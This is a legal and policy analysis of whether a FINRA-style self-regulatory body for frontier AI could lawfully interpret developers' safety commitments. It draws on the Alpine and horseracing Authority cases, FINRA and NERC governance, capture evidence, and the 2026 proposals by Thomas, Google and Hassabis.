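The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service, and a private company prepares the projections the FCC uses to decide how much each carrier pays in. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court held that the company was subordinate to the FCC. According to *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (Duncan, 2026), the Court reasoned that the FCC appointed the company's board, approved its budget, gave it directions and could decide any disputed matter afresh. The company made no policy and was "just doing arithmetic".

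Deciding what "halt further development" means requires judgment rather than arithmetic, so a self-regulatory organization for AI would have to rely on the other parts of that reasoning, which concern the agency's control.

### Alpine's expulsion

In 2022, FINRA sanctioned the brokerage Alpine Securities for violating its rules and ordered it to stop, according to the National Law Review's *Alpine v. FINRA Big News* (2024). FINRA later concluded that Alpine had disobeyed the order, and its enforcement staff sought to expel the firm in an expedited proceeding. The expulsion could have taken effect and put Alpine out of business before the SEC reviewed it.

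Alpine sued, making two alternative arguments that Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* sets out. Alpine argued that FINRA has too much government power if it is private, and that if it is part of the government, nobody appointed its officers as the Constitution requires. The trial court rejected both arguments when it refused to halt the proceeding, as Securities Lawyer 101's *Court of Appeals Partially Rules in Favor of Alpine Securities* (2024) reported. The court held that FINRA is private, so the rules on appointing officers do not apply, and that the SEC's power to review all of FINRA's decisions satisfies the nondelegation doctrine.

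The D.C. Circuit appeals court partly reversed that ruling, 2–1, on November 22, 2024. Alpine had asked for a preliminary injunction, so the judges considered only whether it was likely to win and whether it would suffer irreparable harm before the case ended. They found that FINRA's ability to "unilaterally expel a member" without prior SEC review probably violated the doctrine, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). Under the ruling, FINRA could not carry out an expulsion until the SEC had reviewed its merits or Alpine's time to seek review had run out.

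The trial court thought it was enough that the SEC could review an expulsion, but the appeals court also considered when that review would happen. If the SEC overturned an expulsion a year later, Alpine might have no customers or staff left.

The court let the expedited proceeding itself go ahead. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024) pointed out that the court did not rule on Alpine's main constitutional challenges. The court left open whether FINRA's officers must be appointed by the government and whether FINRA may collect a fine or suspend a member before the SEC reviews the penalty. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025.

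### Why the racing statute divided the courts

The litigation over the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority has tested more of a private regulator's powers. Under the original 2020 act, the FTC had to approve any Authority rule that was consistent with the statute, even if the FTC thought it was bad policy. When people objected to the Authority's rules on horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's views.

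The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in November 2022 that this made the private body superior to the agency. Congress amended the act the following month, giving the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, in language borrowed from the securities statute. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended act found its rulemaking arrangement constitutional, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

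The courts disagreed about enforcement. The Authority, mostly through a private contractor, investigates doping, brings charges and imposes penalties. An FTC administrative law judge can then decide the case afresh, as can the commission itself. The Authority may also go to court for an injunction. The Sixth Circuit upheld these powers in 2023, and the Eighth Circuit did so in 2024. The Fifth Circuit struck them down in July 2024, though the Supreme Court kept that ruling on hold while the litigation continued.

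In June 2025 the Supreme Court vacated all three decisions and told the appeals courts to reconsider them in light of *Consumers' Research*. The Sixth Circuit upheld the act again that December, and the Fifth Circuit struck down the enforcement provisions again on June 11, 2026. The Eighth Circuit had not issued a new decision by July.

Judge Duncan, writing for the Fifth Circuit, argued that FTC review of the final penalty comes too late. In one case, a veterinarian had left two buckets of a newly banned substance in a trailer. The Authority's investigators searched the trailer, fined the vet $5,000 and imposed a 14-month ban. An FTC judge upheld the decision, and the commission declined to review it. Private investigators had done most of what is ordinarily called enforcement before the FTC became involved. Penalties also apply during an appeal unless the FTC or its judge suspends them,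 and many people settle before the FTC sees their cases. The Authority's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings in June 2026.

Duncan compared the arrangement to a city that lets car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers and has the police review the fines afterwards. Most people would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the speed limit.

In *State of Oklahoma v. United States*, the Sixth Circuit held that the FTC has the final say over enforcement as well as rules. The agency can decide any penalty case afresh and write rules on how the Authority investigates. The challengers had also attacked the statute on its face, so they had to show that it could never operate constitutionally. The court left complaints about particular searches or subpoenas for cases in which someone had been subjected to one.

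In their *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026), Sauer, Shumate and colleagues defend the act on the federal government's behalf with a simpler example, in which the Authority watches a video of a race and penalizes a jockey for striking a horse too often. An FTC judge can watch the same video and reach a different conclusion, so the Authority's decision would amount to a recommendation.

The courts also disagree about whether the FTC can fix the problem by rule. In December 2025 the FTC approved a rule requiring the Authority to get FTC permission before issuing a subpoena or filing an enforcement suit. Sauer and colleagues add that the Authority has never issued a subpoena or sought an injunction. But Duncan rejects the idea that an agency can use its own rules to take back powers Congress gave to someone else.

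The Sixth Circuit has the better argument on whether to strike down the whole enforcement scheme, since at least some cases, such as the jockey's, leave the FTC fully in charge of the result. The Fifth Circuit is right that an appeal does not undo a search or give back months of lost work. Congress could avoid much of this dispute by writing the agency's control over investigations and penalties into an AI statute.

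The split remains unresolved. The Authority and the federal government each asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to review the Fifth Circuit's decision. The Fifth Circuit has paused its ruling, so the act still applies in that circuit except in Louisiana, where separate litigation has blocked it.

A Supreme Court ruling against the Authority would not necessarily invalidate FINRA's arrangement. Duncan stressed that the SEC can itself investigate and sue under the securities laws, withdraw FINRA's power to regulate, and remove FINRA's board members for cause, whereas the FTC has no comparable powers over the Authority. He took no position on whether FINRA's arrangement is constitutional, and observed that the courts that upheld it in older cases had not considered a nondelegation challenge to FINRA's enforcement powers.

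### When an interpretation needs an agency

The doctrine can apply to interpretation, although none of these cases was mainly about it. Duncan's opinion quotes an earlier Supreme Court statement that interpreting a law in order to carry it out is "the very essence of 'execution'". A private body that issued binding interpretations of a federal AI law would therefore exercise executive power.

A developer's voluntary promise is not a law. If several developers signed a contract to accept an industry body's reading of their safety frameworks, the body would be acting much like an arbitrator, and the doctrine would have little to say about it. The position changes if Congress imposes penalties for breaking a framework and lets the body decide what the framework means. (If California gave a private body that role under SB 53, the challenge would rest mainly on the state's constitution and on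 due process, because the federal doctrine limits what Congress can give away.)

Suppose Congress passed a statute fining any developer that broke its own promise to "halt further development" of a dangerous model. An SRO supervised by a federal agency would then have to decide what "halt" means.

The SRO's staff might first tell one developer by letter that small training runs for safety tests are consistent with a halt. If the letter is not binding, the agency does not have to approve it. The racing plaintiffs argued that the Authority could evade the FTC by issuing guidance. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument because such guidance would lack the force of law and the FTC could overrule it.

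In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court noted that the private company's projections had no legal or practical effect until the FCC acted. But a letter that every inspector treated as the rule would have a large practical effect. The agency should therefore at least see the letters and be able to withdraw any it disagrees with.

If the SRO announced that "halt" forbids all training above a certain size, and that every developer must follow this reading, the announcement would work like a rule, so the agency would need the final say over it. The safest arrangement is to require the agency's approval in advance, as FERC already does for NERC's interpretations. FERC cannot rewrite them, but it can refuse approval because it disagrees with the substance, as it did with an interpretation about Duke Energy's laptops. The FTC could not refuse approval on that ground under the original racing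 act.

Reviewing an interpretation after it takes effect might also be enough. Under the SEC's Rule 19b-4, some interpretations take effect on filing, and the SEC has 60 days to suspend them. The racing plaintiffs complained of a similar gap, in which a rule could bind them while the FTC was still working to change it. The Fifth Circuit called this a hypothetical problem that did not make the statute invalid on its face, and left it for a future case. A developer could bring such a case if it were fined during the gap under an interpretation that the agency later rejected.

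The SRO might find that a developer broke its promise to halt by continuing a large training run, and fine it $1 million. Under the Sixth Circuit's approach, the agency can review the decision afterwards, but it has to decide for itself what "halt" means. If the agency asked only whether the SRO's reading was reasonable, a private body would be choosing between two reasonable readings, and that choice could determine whether the developer was liable. The Fifth Circuit would also object if the SRO had investigated and charged the developer without the agency's control.

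*Alpine* suggests that the severity of the penalty matters too. The SRO can refund a fine. But if it made a developer withdraw its main model for three months, winning its case later would not bring back the customers who had moved to a competitor. An order like that should wait for the agency's review. Waiting could be dangerous if the model was unsafe, so Congress would need to let the agency issue an emergency order itself.

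These safeguards work only if the agency can judge the question. An official can easily review a video of a horse race, but reviewing a finding about "halt" might require working through training records and deciding whether a run was a safety test or further development. The main argument for an SRO is that the government has too few people who can do this. Courts may be satisfied if the agency has the legal power to decide afresh, even if it nearly always adopts the SRO's view. The public would then get less accountability than the statute appears to provide.

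Who sits on the SRO's panels also matters. The racing plaintiffs relied on *Carter Coal* to argue that the Authority let interested people regulate their competitors. They lost because the act bars people with various financial ties to racing from the board and from the independent committee seats, and because they had no evidence of actual self-dealing. Thomas proposes that an AI body borrow developers' staff for its technical committees. A statute that let those employees vote on whether a rival had broken its commitments would invite a due process challenge.

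### Two objections to a FINRA for AI

Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, posted *Move Fast and Delegate Things* in August 2026. In the abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), Frazier accepts much of the case for giving authority to private experts. The government knows less about AI than developers do, and its procedures are too slow. Other countries might trust an independent evaluator more than one run entirely by the US government.

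But Frazier considers this argument incomplete, because audited self-regulation has failed repeatedly and its advocates may not fully acknowledge the constitutional barriers. A defender can answer the constitutional objection by citing the racing cases, in which judges have said fairly precisely what control an agency needs over a private body's rules. Those cases do not address the concern about failure, since self-regulation can fail even under a constitutional statute.

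The Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free markets and limited government, makes a more sweeping objection. Writing on its behalf in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional, so Congress cannot copy it. The argument rests on the Appointments Clause rather than the nondelegation doctrine. The clause requires the president to nominate senior federal officers and the Senate to confirm them, although Congress may let the president, the courts or department heads appoint "inferior" officers. FINRA's officials inspect firms, write rules and enforce federal law, but none of them is appointed in any of these ways. The foundation made the same argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

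Defenders can reply that the clause covers only the government. The Supreme Court's leading test for whether a body is part of the government comes from *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995). The Court held that Amtrak was, because Congress had created it by a special law, for government purposes, and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The Fifth Circuit applied that test to the racing Authority and found it private, because its founders had incorporated it in Delaware shortly before Congress passed the act and the government appoints none of its board. An AI body set up by developers could probably count as private under the same test.

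The Reason Foundation's brief in the racing case, *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, argues for a different test, under which anyone with continuing and significant authority under federal law is an officer, even if they work for a private organization. Berry (2026) made a similar argument in December for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*. The Fifth Circuit replied that the precedents for this test concerned people who already worked for the government, and that the nondelegation doctrine prevents Congress from evading the Appointments Clause by giving unsupervised power to a private company.

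That reply follows the precedents, but the result is a little odd. Whether someone who can fine people for breaking federal law needs a government appointment may depend on who filed the incorporation papers. The Supreme Court could reject that distinction without accepting Morgan's whole argument.

Congress could also meet the objection by having the supervising agency appoint the AI body's board, as the SEC does for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors. Agency heads can lawfully appoint inferior officers, and in *Consumers' Research* the Supreme Court counted the FCC's power to appoint the private company's board as evidence of control. But the industry would no longer choose who runs the body, and a board of government officers would raise questions about whether the president could fire its members.

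A more modest design would have the private body publish advisory interpretations of developers' commitments and leave investigations and penalties to the agency. Morgan's objection would then be much weaker, because the body would not inspect firms, write binding rules or punish anyone. A developer could ignore an interpretation it disliked, but would have to defend its own if the agency brought a case.

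## Who controls FINRA and NERC, and whether industry control biases them

Industry representatives hold ten of the 24 seats on FINRA's board, and in November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let them hold a majority. Power companies have no seats on NERC's board, but they help elect it and vote on every interpretation. Researchers have found signs of industry bias at FINRA, mostly in its arbitration system. There is much less evidence about bias in interpretation, and the clearest example comes from NERC, which has the more independent board.

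### Who sits on the boards

FINRA's by-law *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* requires public governors to outnumber industry governors. Member firms elect seven of the ten industry governors. Three of the seven come from firms with up to 150 registered staff, one from mid-sized firms and three from firms with 500 or more, according to the Federal Register (2008). The other three industry governors represent particular lines of business, such as brokers affiliated with insurers. The chief executive has one seat and public governors fill the rest, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), so 13 of the 24 board members are public governors.

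The by-laws define a public governor mainly as someone with no material business relationship with a broker, so a retired brokerage executive can qualify. PIABA's *FINRA Governance Review* found that many public governors had long careers in the securities industry before joining, and that few were known mainly as advocates for investors. PIABA is an association of lawyers who represent investors against brokers, so it has a stake in the issue. But the trade press also took the criticism seriously, and InvestmentNews' *Finra needs to get serious about its pledge to protect investors* (2017) asked whether FINRA's commitment to investor protection was only talk.

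The chair of FINRA's board, Scott Curtis, is chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James (Randall, 2026, *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg*). The by-laws give the chair little power beyond presiding at meetings.

FINRA's proposal would shrink the board to between 13 and 20 members, with one or two more industry governors than public ones, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026). On a board of 13, the industry could have seven seats, the public five and the chief executive one. The industry could also hold majorities on the nominations and regulatory policy committees, but not on the audit committee. The change to the nominations committee may matter most, because it would give the industry more influence over which public governors join the board.

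FINRA argues that the new board would be more efficient, draw on a wider range of firms and make better use of their expertise. The SEC published the proposal for comment on November 10.

NERC's board consists of independent trustees and its chief executive. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act requires NERC to be independent of the companies that own, operate and use the grid, but also to give them fair representation in choosing its directors. A committee of members' representatives therefore elects the trustees. Daily Energy Insider's *NERC announces board of trustees changes* (2017) reported that the committee had re-elected three trustees for three-year terms.

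FERC also supervises how NERC governs itself. It ruled on an early version of NERC's bylaws in its *Order on Governance Issues* (2006), and NERC (2024) had to ask FERC for permission to remove the regional entities from its membership and from the committee that elects trustees. The regional entities audit power companies under authority that NERC delegates to them, so it was presumably awkward for them to help choose their own supervisors. But two of them had also voted against the lenient answer to Duke Energy, and removing the regional entities from the committee gives the companies they audit a larger share of its votes.

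| | FINRA | NERC |
|---|---|---|
| Industry seats on the board | 10 of 24 | None |
| Who chooses the board | Firms elect seven governors; the board appoints most of the others | Members' representatives elect the trustees |
| Who pays | Brokers, through fees | Utilities, roughly in proportion to the electricity their customers use |
| Agency's control over money | SEC reviews changes to fees | FERC approves the annual budget |
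| Who writes interpretations | Staff | A drafting team, subject to a company vote |

### Money, staff and outsiders

Brokers have to pay FINRA's fees and utilities have to pay NERC's, so a company that dislikes an interpretation cannot retaliate by withholding its money, as it could with a voluntary industry body.

Fines could bias FINRA toward reading rules too strictly if the money increased its staff's budget. FINRA (2026) says it accounts for fines separately from its operating budget and restricts how it can spend them.

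Both bodies hire their own staff outside the civil service. FINRA now requires its regulatory staff to take the same qualification exams as brokers, according to its April 2026 progress report. This should improve their technical knowledge, but staff who qualify the same way as brokers may also come to share brokers' assumptions.

Outsiders can see more of NERC's work than of FINRA's. NERC posts the papers its trustees read and the drafts of each interpretation, whereas FINRA publishes a short report after a board meeting and usually shows the public an interpretive letter only once it is final. FINRA is more open about proposed rules than about its board meetings and interpretations. One proposal, on brokers' outside activities, drew more than 2,000 comments to the SEC. FINRA's *Governance* also lists 13 committees and five regional ones that advise it on rules and industry trends.

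Most of FINRA's decisions about what its advertising rules allow never become letters. Staff review about 70,000 advertisements and other communications from member firms each year and send up to 9,000 revision notices, so they object to at most about one in eight. Each review applies general words such as "fair and balanced" to a particular text, but outsiders see almost none of the results.

### Evidence of bias at FINRA

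The best-documented case of capture, in which an industry steers its regulator toward its own interests, involved FINRA's predecessor, the NASD. The NASD owned the Nasdaq stock market and regulated the dealers who traded there. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined 100 of the most active Nasdaq stocks. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, but almost never used odd eighths for 70 of the stocks. The gap between their buying and selling prices was therefore at least 25 cents, at their customers' expense.

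The SEC found in 1996 that the NASD had failed to investigate and enforce some rules adequately, and that dealers had exercised undue influence over its regulatory work. The SEC's order imposed 14 undertakings, including substantial public representation on the board. FINRA now argues that the NASD's sale of Nasdaq in 2006 removed the conflicts behind that order, and it has applied separately for relief from the undertaking on board seats. The sale did remove a serious conflict, but brokers still have an interest in how strictly FINRA reads and enforces its rules, and an industry majority would give them more influence over both.

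More recent evidence comes from FINRA's arbitration forum, where customers usually have to take disputes with their brokers. Both sides help select arbitrators from a randomly generated list. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2018) examined about 9,000 cases and found that arbitrators who tended to favor the industry were 40% more likely to be selected than those who tended to favor customers. Because the lists were random, the difference must have come from the parties' choices. Brokerages appear in many cases and learn the arbitrators' records, while most customers appear only once. In the paper's model, arbitrators who compete for work all become more favorable to the industry.

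This happens even though no broker controls FINRA's board. The evidence is about arbitration, but the same mechanism could easily affect the interpretation of AI safety commitments. If AI developers helped choose the experts who interpret their commitments, they would know the candidates' records much better than a member of the public would, and experts who wanted to be appointed again would know who was likely to be choosing.

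Brokers can also ask arbitrators to remove customers' complaints from BrokerCheck, the public database of brokers' records. Honigsberg and Jacob (2021) found in *Deleting Misconduct* that brokers who had obtained a removal were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct. Some of the deleted complaints may have been false, but as a group they signaled a higher risk of misconduct, and investors could no longer see them. FINRA tightened the process in 2023. When a broker files a separate request for removal, all three arbitrators on the panel must now agree to it. They are drawn at random from a special list, so the broker has no say in choosing them.

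Investors' lawyers still see FINRA's arbitration forum shifting in the industry's favor. PIABA (2026) opposed changes FINRA suggested in Regulatory Notice 26-06, arguing that they would allow more dismissals before a hearing and shrink the pool of arbitrators.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2012 that the SEC had focused on FINRA's regulatory programs and done little or no review of its governance and executive pay. An agency is less able to correct bias in an SRO if it seldom inspects the areas where that bias might start.

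### Evidence about interpretation

None of these studies measured whether FINRA's interpretive letters favor brokers. Over 17 years of letters, the staff loosened their position on related performance (showing investors the returns of a manager's other accounts), but that is weak evidence of capture. Firms write in when they want permission, and FINRA can decline to answer, so the published letters would probably lean toward permission even if the staff were fair. A researcher would also need the rejected requests and the phone calls to detect bias.

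There is less statistical research on NERC, but the Duke Energy case is direct evidence of how NERC interprets its rules. Its independent trustees adopted the industry's lenient interpretation nine days after the ballot closed, and only FERC's review stopped it.

One case cannot establish a pattern, but this one shows that keeping the industry off the board is not enough if the industry controls the text that reaches the board. FINRA's board does not review staff letters, so even an industry majority would affect them only indirectly, for instance by choosing the chief executive or setting the legal office's priorities.

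### Accountable to whom?

Brokers have long complained that FINRA does not answer to them. Member firms elect fewer than a third of its governors and must belong even if they dislike its rules. Other critics complain that FINRA does not answer to voters. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), an opinion piece by Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy, cites an earlier Examiner article that called SROs an "administrative state inside the administrative state". Hoefer still supports an SRO for AI, provided the government keeps the final say.

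The two complaints call for opposite remedies. An industry majority would make FINRA more accountable to brokers and probably less accountable to everyone else. Congress has mostly increased government oversight instead. In 1975, after self-regulation fell short, Congress gave the SEC more power over SROs' rules and disciplinary decisions, as the Cato Institute describes. Some commentators call the gradual shift the "federalization" of self-regulation.

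FINRA says in its defense that its rules depend on engagement with firms, investors and others. It invites public comment on many proposals before its board authorizes them, often changes them in response, and then files them with the SEC for another round of comment. It also says that professional staff control enforcement decisions and that members play no part in adjudication. This is a good defense of its rulemaking but a much weaker one of its interpretive letters, which skip all of these steps.

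Steele (2026) makes a more limited case for SROs in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, an article for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. Steele, a former Treasury official, argues from the history of financial regulation that SROs could play a narrow role in AI regulation but can never replace public oversight. He also warns against a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

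A body that interprets what counts as an "acceptable" level of risk may in practice decide how much danger the public has to live with. Interpretation stays a narrow task only if a public agency can reject the body's interpretation and somebody accountable to voters can set a stricter rule when the existing wording is too weak. FERC had both options in 2010, when it proposed to accept NERC's interpretation of a weak standard and order a better standard.

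Steele's worry about established companies applies to strict readings as well as lenient ones. Suppose several frameworks promise "strong security", and the SRO decides that this requires a dedicated team of 200 people. The largest developers might already employ such a team, while a smaller competitor with equally safe systems could not afford one. If the largest developers dominated the SRO, the strict ruling would serve their interests.

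### The supervising agency after Trump v. Slaughter

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court made the agencies that oversee FINRA and NERC less independent of the president. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it held 6–3 that Congress cannot prevent the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected them. A companion decision, *Trump v. Cook*, preserved the protection for Federal Reserve governors by a 5–4 vote, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026).

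The Court reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues people, and that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president. The ruling directly covers only the FTC. But FERC's commissioners have similar protections from removal, which are now "on precarious legal footing", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The securities laws never expressly protected SEC commissioners from removal, though courts had often assumed they were protected.

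A president can now put much more pressure on an agency that reviews interpretations. If a developer with allies in the White House wanted a generous reading of its promise to halt development, the president could threaten to fire commissioners who rejected that reading. The president could also threaten commissioners to get a harsh reading of a promise made by a developer the president disliked.

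Some people see this as a reason to rely more on private bodies. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator controlled by the White House. The president cannot directly fire the governors of FINRA or the trustees of NERC, so members of a private board would be more secure in their jobs than the officials supervising them.

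Their decisions would not be equally secure. The private nondelegation doctrine requires the agency to control any government power the SRO exercises, so a president who controls the agency can still control the outcome, to the extent the agency's powers allow. The SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules, so a president could use it to impose a preferred reading. Through FERC, a president could block a NERC interpretation but not dictate a replacement. FERC's arrangement would protect an AI body better against political instructions, but it would leave some questions unanswered.

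Insulating a private board from the president also doesn't protect it from pressure by its own member companies. If the president and the companies want the same thing, neither the board nor the agency is likely to resist. Having the agency appoint the board would reduce the industry's influence, but *Slaughter* left open whether a president can directly remove officials whom an agency appoints.

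Congress still has some ways to limit presidential influence. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote before an agency can act. A supermajority rule could force the president's party to win over at least one commissioner from the other party. But the president could fire that commissioner and leave the seat empty, and the agency might then be unable to approve anything. Published reasons and court review would be more reliable safeguards because they make a politically motivated answer easier to identify and challenge, even if every commissioner supports it.

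### An industry with only a few firms

FINRA regulates more than 3,200 firms and NERC more than a thousand grid companies, while an AI body might begin with about five developers. Hoefer warns that having so few members would make capture a particular risk, and thinks those developers should not decide which companies the body covers.

An AI body with only a few members would depend on each one for funding far more than FINRA does. If FINRA's members shared its $1.3 billion budget equally, each would pay about $400,000, and losing one would barely affect the budget. If five developers shared an AI body's costs equally, each would provide a fifth of its money, so a developer that threatened to challenge its fees in court or move the relevant work abroad could put many of the staff's jobs at risk.

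FINRA reserves board seats for small and large firms, and NERC gives different kinds of company separate blocs of votes. These arrangements work because the companies' interests differ. For example, a small broker may welcome a rule that burdens a large bank. Five developers that train similar models in similar ways would have fewer such disagreements, especially over a vague word that appears in all their frameworks.

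When their interests do differ, they may be too closely involved to judge fairly. Suppose the five had two seats each on a ten-seat industry panel, and the panel had to decide whether one of them had promised to stop a training run. If that developer's representatives stepped aside, all eight remaining members would work for its direct competitors. They might rule strictly because they could gain customers, or leniently because they expected to need the same favor next year. Regular talks among rivals about when each must stop training could also raise antitrust concerns.

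Public members would help an AI body only if it could find enough of them. Thousands of people know how a brokerage works, including many who left the industry long ago. The people who understand frontier training runs mostly work for a few developers, have recently left one, or might want to join one. A rule like FINRA's, which looks mainly at current business ties, would let most of the recent leavers and potential hires serve as public members. An AI body would need a stricter definition of a public member, covering shares in developers, recent employment and research funding. It would probably also have to pay its experts well enough that they did not depend on developers for their next job.

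## The AI bodies proposed in 2026

Between April and July 2026, a law student, Google, the head of Google DeepMind and the US Treasury secretary each proposed or helped develop an AI regulator modeled on FINRA, under federal supervision. By September, three developers were planning a similar body without government supervision. None of these plans specifies how the body would interpret a developer's existing promises, though at least one would require someone to interpret them.

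### A law student's blueprint

In April, Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed building on the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary industry group that included every major developer except Elon Musk's xAI. Congress would create a new agency, which would recognize the Forum as the industry's SRO. Companies above certain levels of computing power, revenue or research spending would have to join, which Thomas thought might mean a dozen members. Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors whom the agency approved. Members' fees would fund the Forum, and the agency would have the final say over its rules and penalties.

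Thomas gives the example of a model that scores above a threshold on the Forum's own test of biological risk. The developer would have to submit the results of further tests before releasing it. If the developer released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend it and impose a fine. If the Forum did nothing, the agency could go to court.

This example doesn't use the developer's own commitments. The threshold is a score the Forum has chosen, so nobody has to decide what OpenAI meant by "meaningful counterfactual assistance". But "inadequate" results would require more safeguards, and somebody would have to decide which results are inadequate. Some of the vague wording would move from each company's framework into a shared rulebook. That is an improvement, since an agency would approve the wording and one interpretation could apply to all developers.

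Thomas changed much of the plan in July. The revised version would cover any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ floating point operations (the arithmetic steps of training), a level only a few models had reached. The supervising agency would update the threshold, because existing members could otherwise set it to suit themselves. Foreign developers would have to obey the rules but could not vote or hold board seats. Companies that deploy open-weight models, which anyone can download, would answer directly to the agency.

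Members would elect the industry governors instead of each having a seat, which would make it harder for one company to push through rules that favor it. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. An independent candidate would need a majority among both the industry governors and the independent governors already serving, and the agency could veto the choice. Only the board could remove a governor, which Thomas intends as protection from political pressure after *Slaughter*. The double vote is a weakness because it would let developers block any independent candidate they consider too strict. FINRA's arbitrators face similar pressure when brokers help choose them.

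The money would come from a levy on companies that sell computing power, and those companies would pass the cost on to their customers. A developer could no longer threaten the budget by withholding its fees, as it could have under the April plan. Google would keep some leverage because it sells computing power and also develops models.

Thomas's preferred supervisor is an expanded Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models. Every new SRO rule would need CAISI's approval, as NERC's standards need FERC's. CAISI could also order the SRO to propose a rule by a deadline and, if the response fell short, write its own rule, which FERC cannot do.

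Thomas does not provide for interpretations, either through formal requests like NERC's or staff letters like FINRA's. The closest thing is his procedure for alleged violations. Staff would audit developers, and a developer that disputed a finding would first enter talks to fix the problem. The rare cases that talks could not resolve would go to formal adjudication, with appeals to the SRO's board, the agency and a federal court.

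Most disagreements about meaning would therefore end in settlements, and Thomas does not say whether anyone else would see the terms. If staff agreed with one developer that a halt allows small training runs, its competitors and the public might never find out. If the SRO published that reading instead, the agency would have to approve it only if it counted as a new rule, a question the NASD got wrong in *Fiero*.

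Each developer would also name safety officers, who would form a cross-company committee that could communicate directly with the SRO's board. Thomas borrows this idea from one of NERC's technical committees. The safety officers would be an obvious choice to draft an interpretation, but they would work for the companies it applied to, as did the volunteers who answered Duke Energy.

### Google's auditors

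Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) relies much more on the frameworks developers have already published. It proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO). Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. The 10²⁶ threshold could initially define a frontier model, until the FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology replaced it with a test of dangerous capabilities. The board would consist of independent directors and industry representatives, in proportions Google does not give. The industry would fund the FARO, and Google suggests the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department as its supervisor.

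The FARO would eventually set standards for building, testing and deploying frontier models. Until then, each developer would follow its own published framework and could hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had done so. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would also declare to the FARO that it had followed its framework.

An auditor must decide what OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" means before checking whether OpenAI kept it. Google does not say whether the auditor, the developer or the FARO should make that decision. By default, it would probably be made by the auditor, which the developer hires and pays. Two auditors could also interpret the same word differently for two developers, and Google proposes no way to reconcile their interpretations.

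Google would restrict auditors to standardized sets of documents, such as model cards, the summaries that developers publish about each model. A model card might show which safety tests a developer ran, but it would probably not show whether a large training run continued in August. The developer could also fix problems before the auditor finished the report, which would then go to the FARO in confidence.

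Google has a fair reason for secrecy, since an audit may describe security weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. But that reason doesn't apply to the auditor's interpretation of the framework, which the FARO could publish while keeping the findings private. Under the proposal as written, a developer could persuade its auditor to adopt a looser interpretation, and nobody outside the FARO would know.

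Google's president of global affairs described the audits as "voluntary" when introducing the proposal (Walker (2026)). Google says the government could later require audits of the models themselves, once the FARO has adopted technical standards. In the years before that, when developers' own commitments would matter most, a developer might be able to avoid an unfavorable interpretation of its commitments by not hiring an auditor.

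### Hassabis's tests

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on July 14. It called for a standards body that would test models for dangerous capabilities. The body would cover any organization whose model reached certain scores on the body's benchmarks, regardless of the organization's country or whether the model was open. Less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt.

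The board of the body Hassabis proposes would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. He doesn't say how many seats, if any, the large developers would have. Industry would probably provide most of the funding. The federal government would oversee the body, but he doesn't name an agency.

At first, developers would voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body would update the tests often, perhaps every quarter at first.

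A test score needs less interpretation than a phrase like "acceptable level". A pass mark could replace the argument about how many novices a model has to help before it crosses OpenAI's biology threshold. Someone would still have to choose the pass mark, but it would apply to every developer, and the body could publish it.

Tests work less well for promises about what a company will do, because no test of a model can show whether its developer halted development. Hassabis would let the body coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if the situation became serious enough, but he does not say who would decide that or what would count as slowing down. The dispute about OpenAI's partial pause could then recur across the industry, because the meaning of stopping would still be unsettled.

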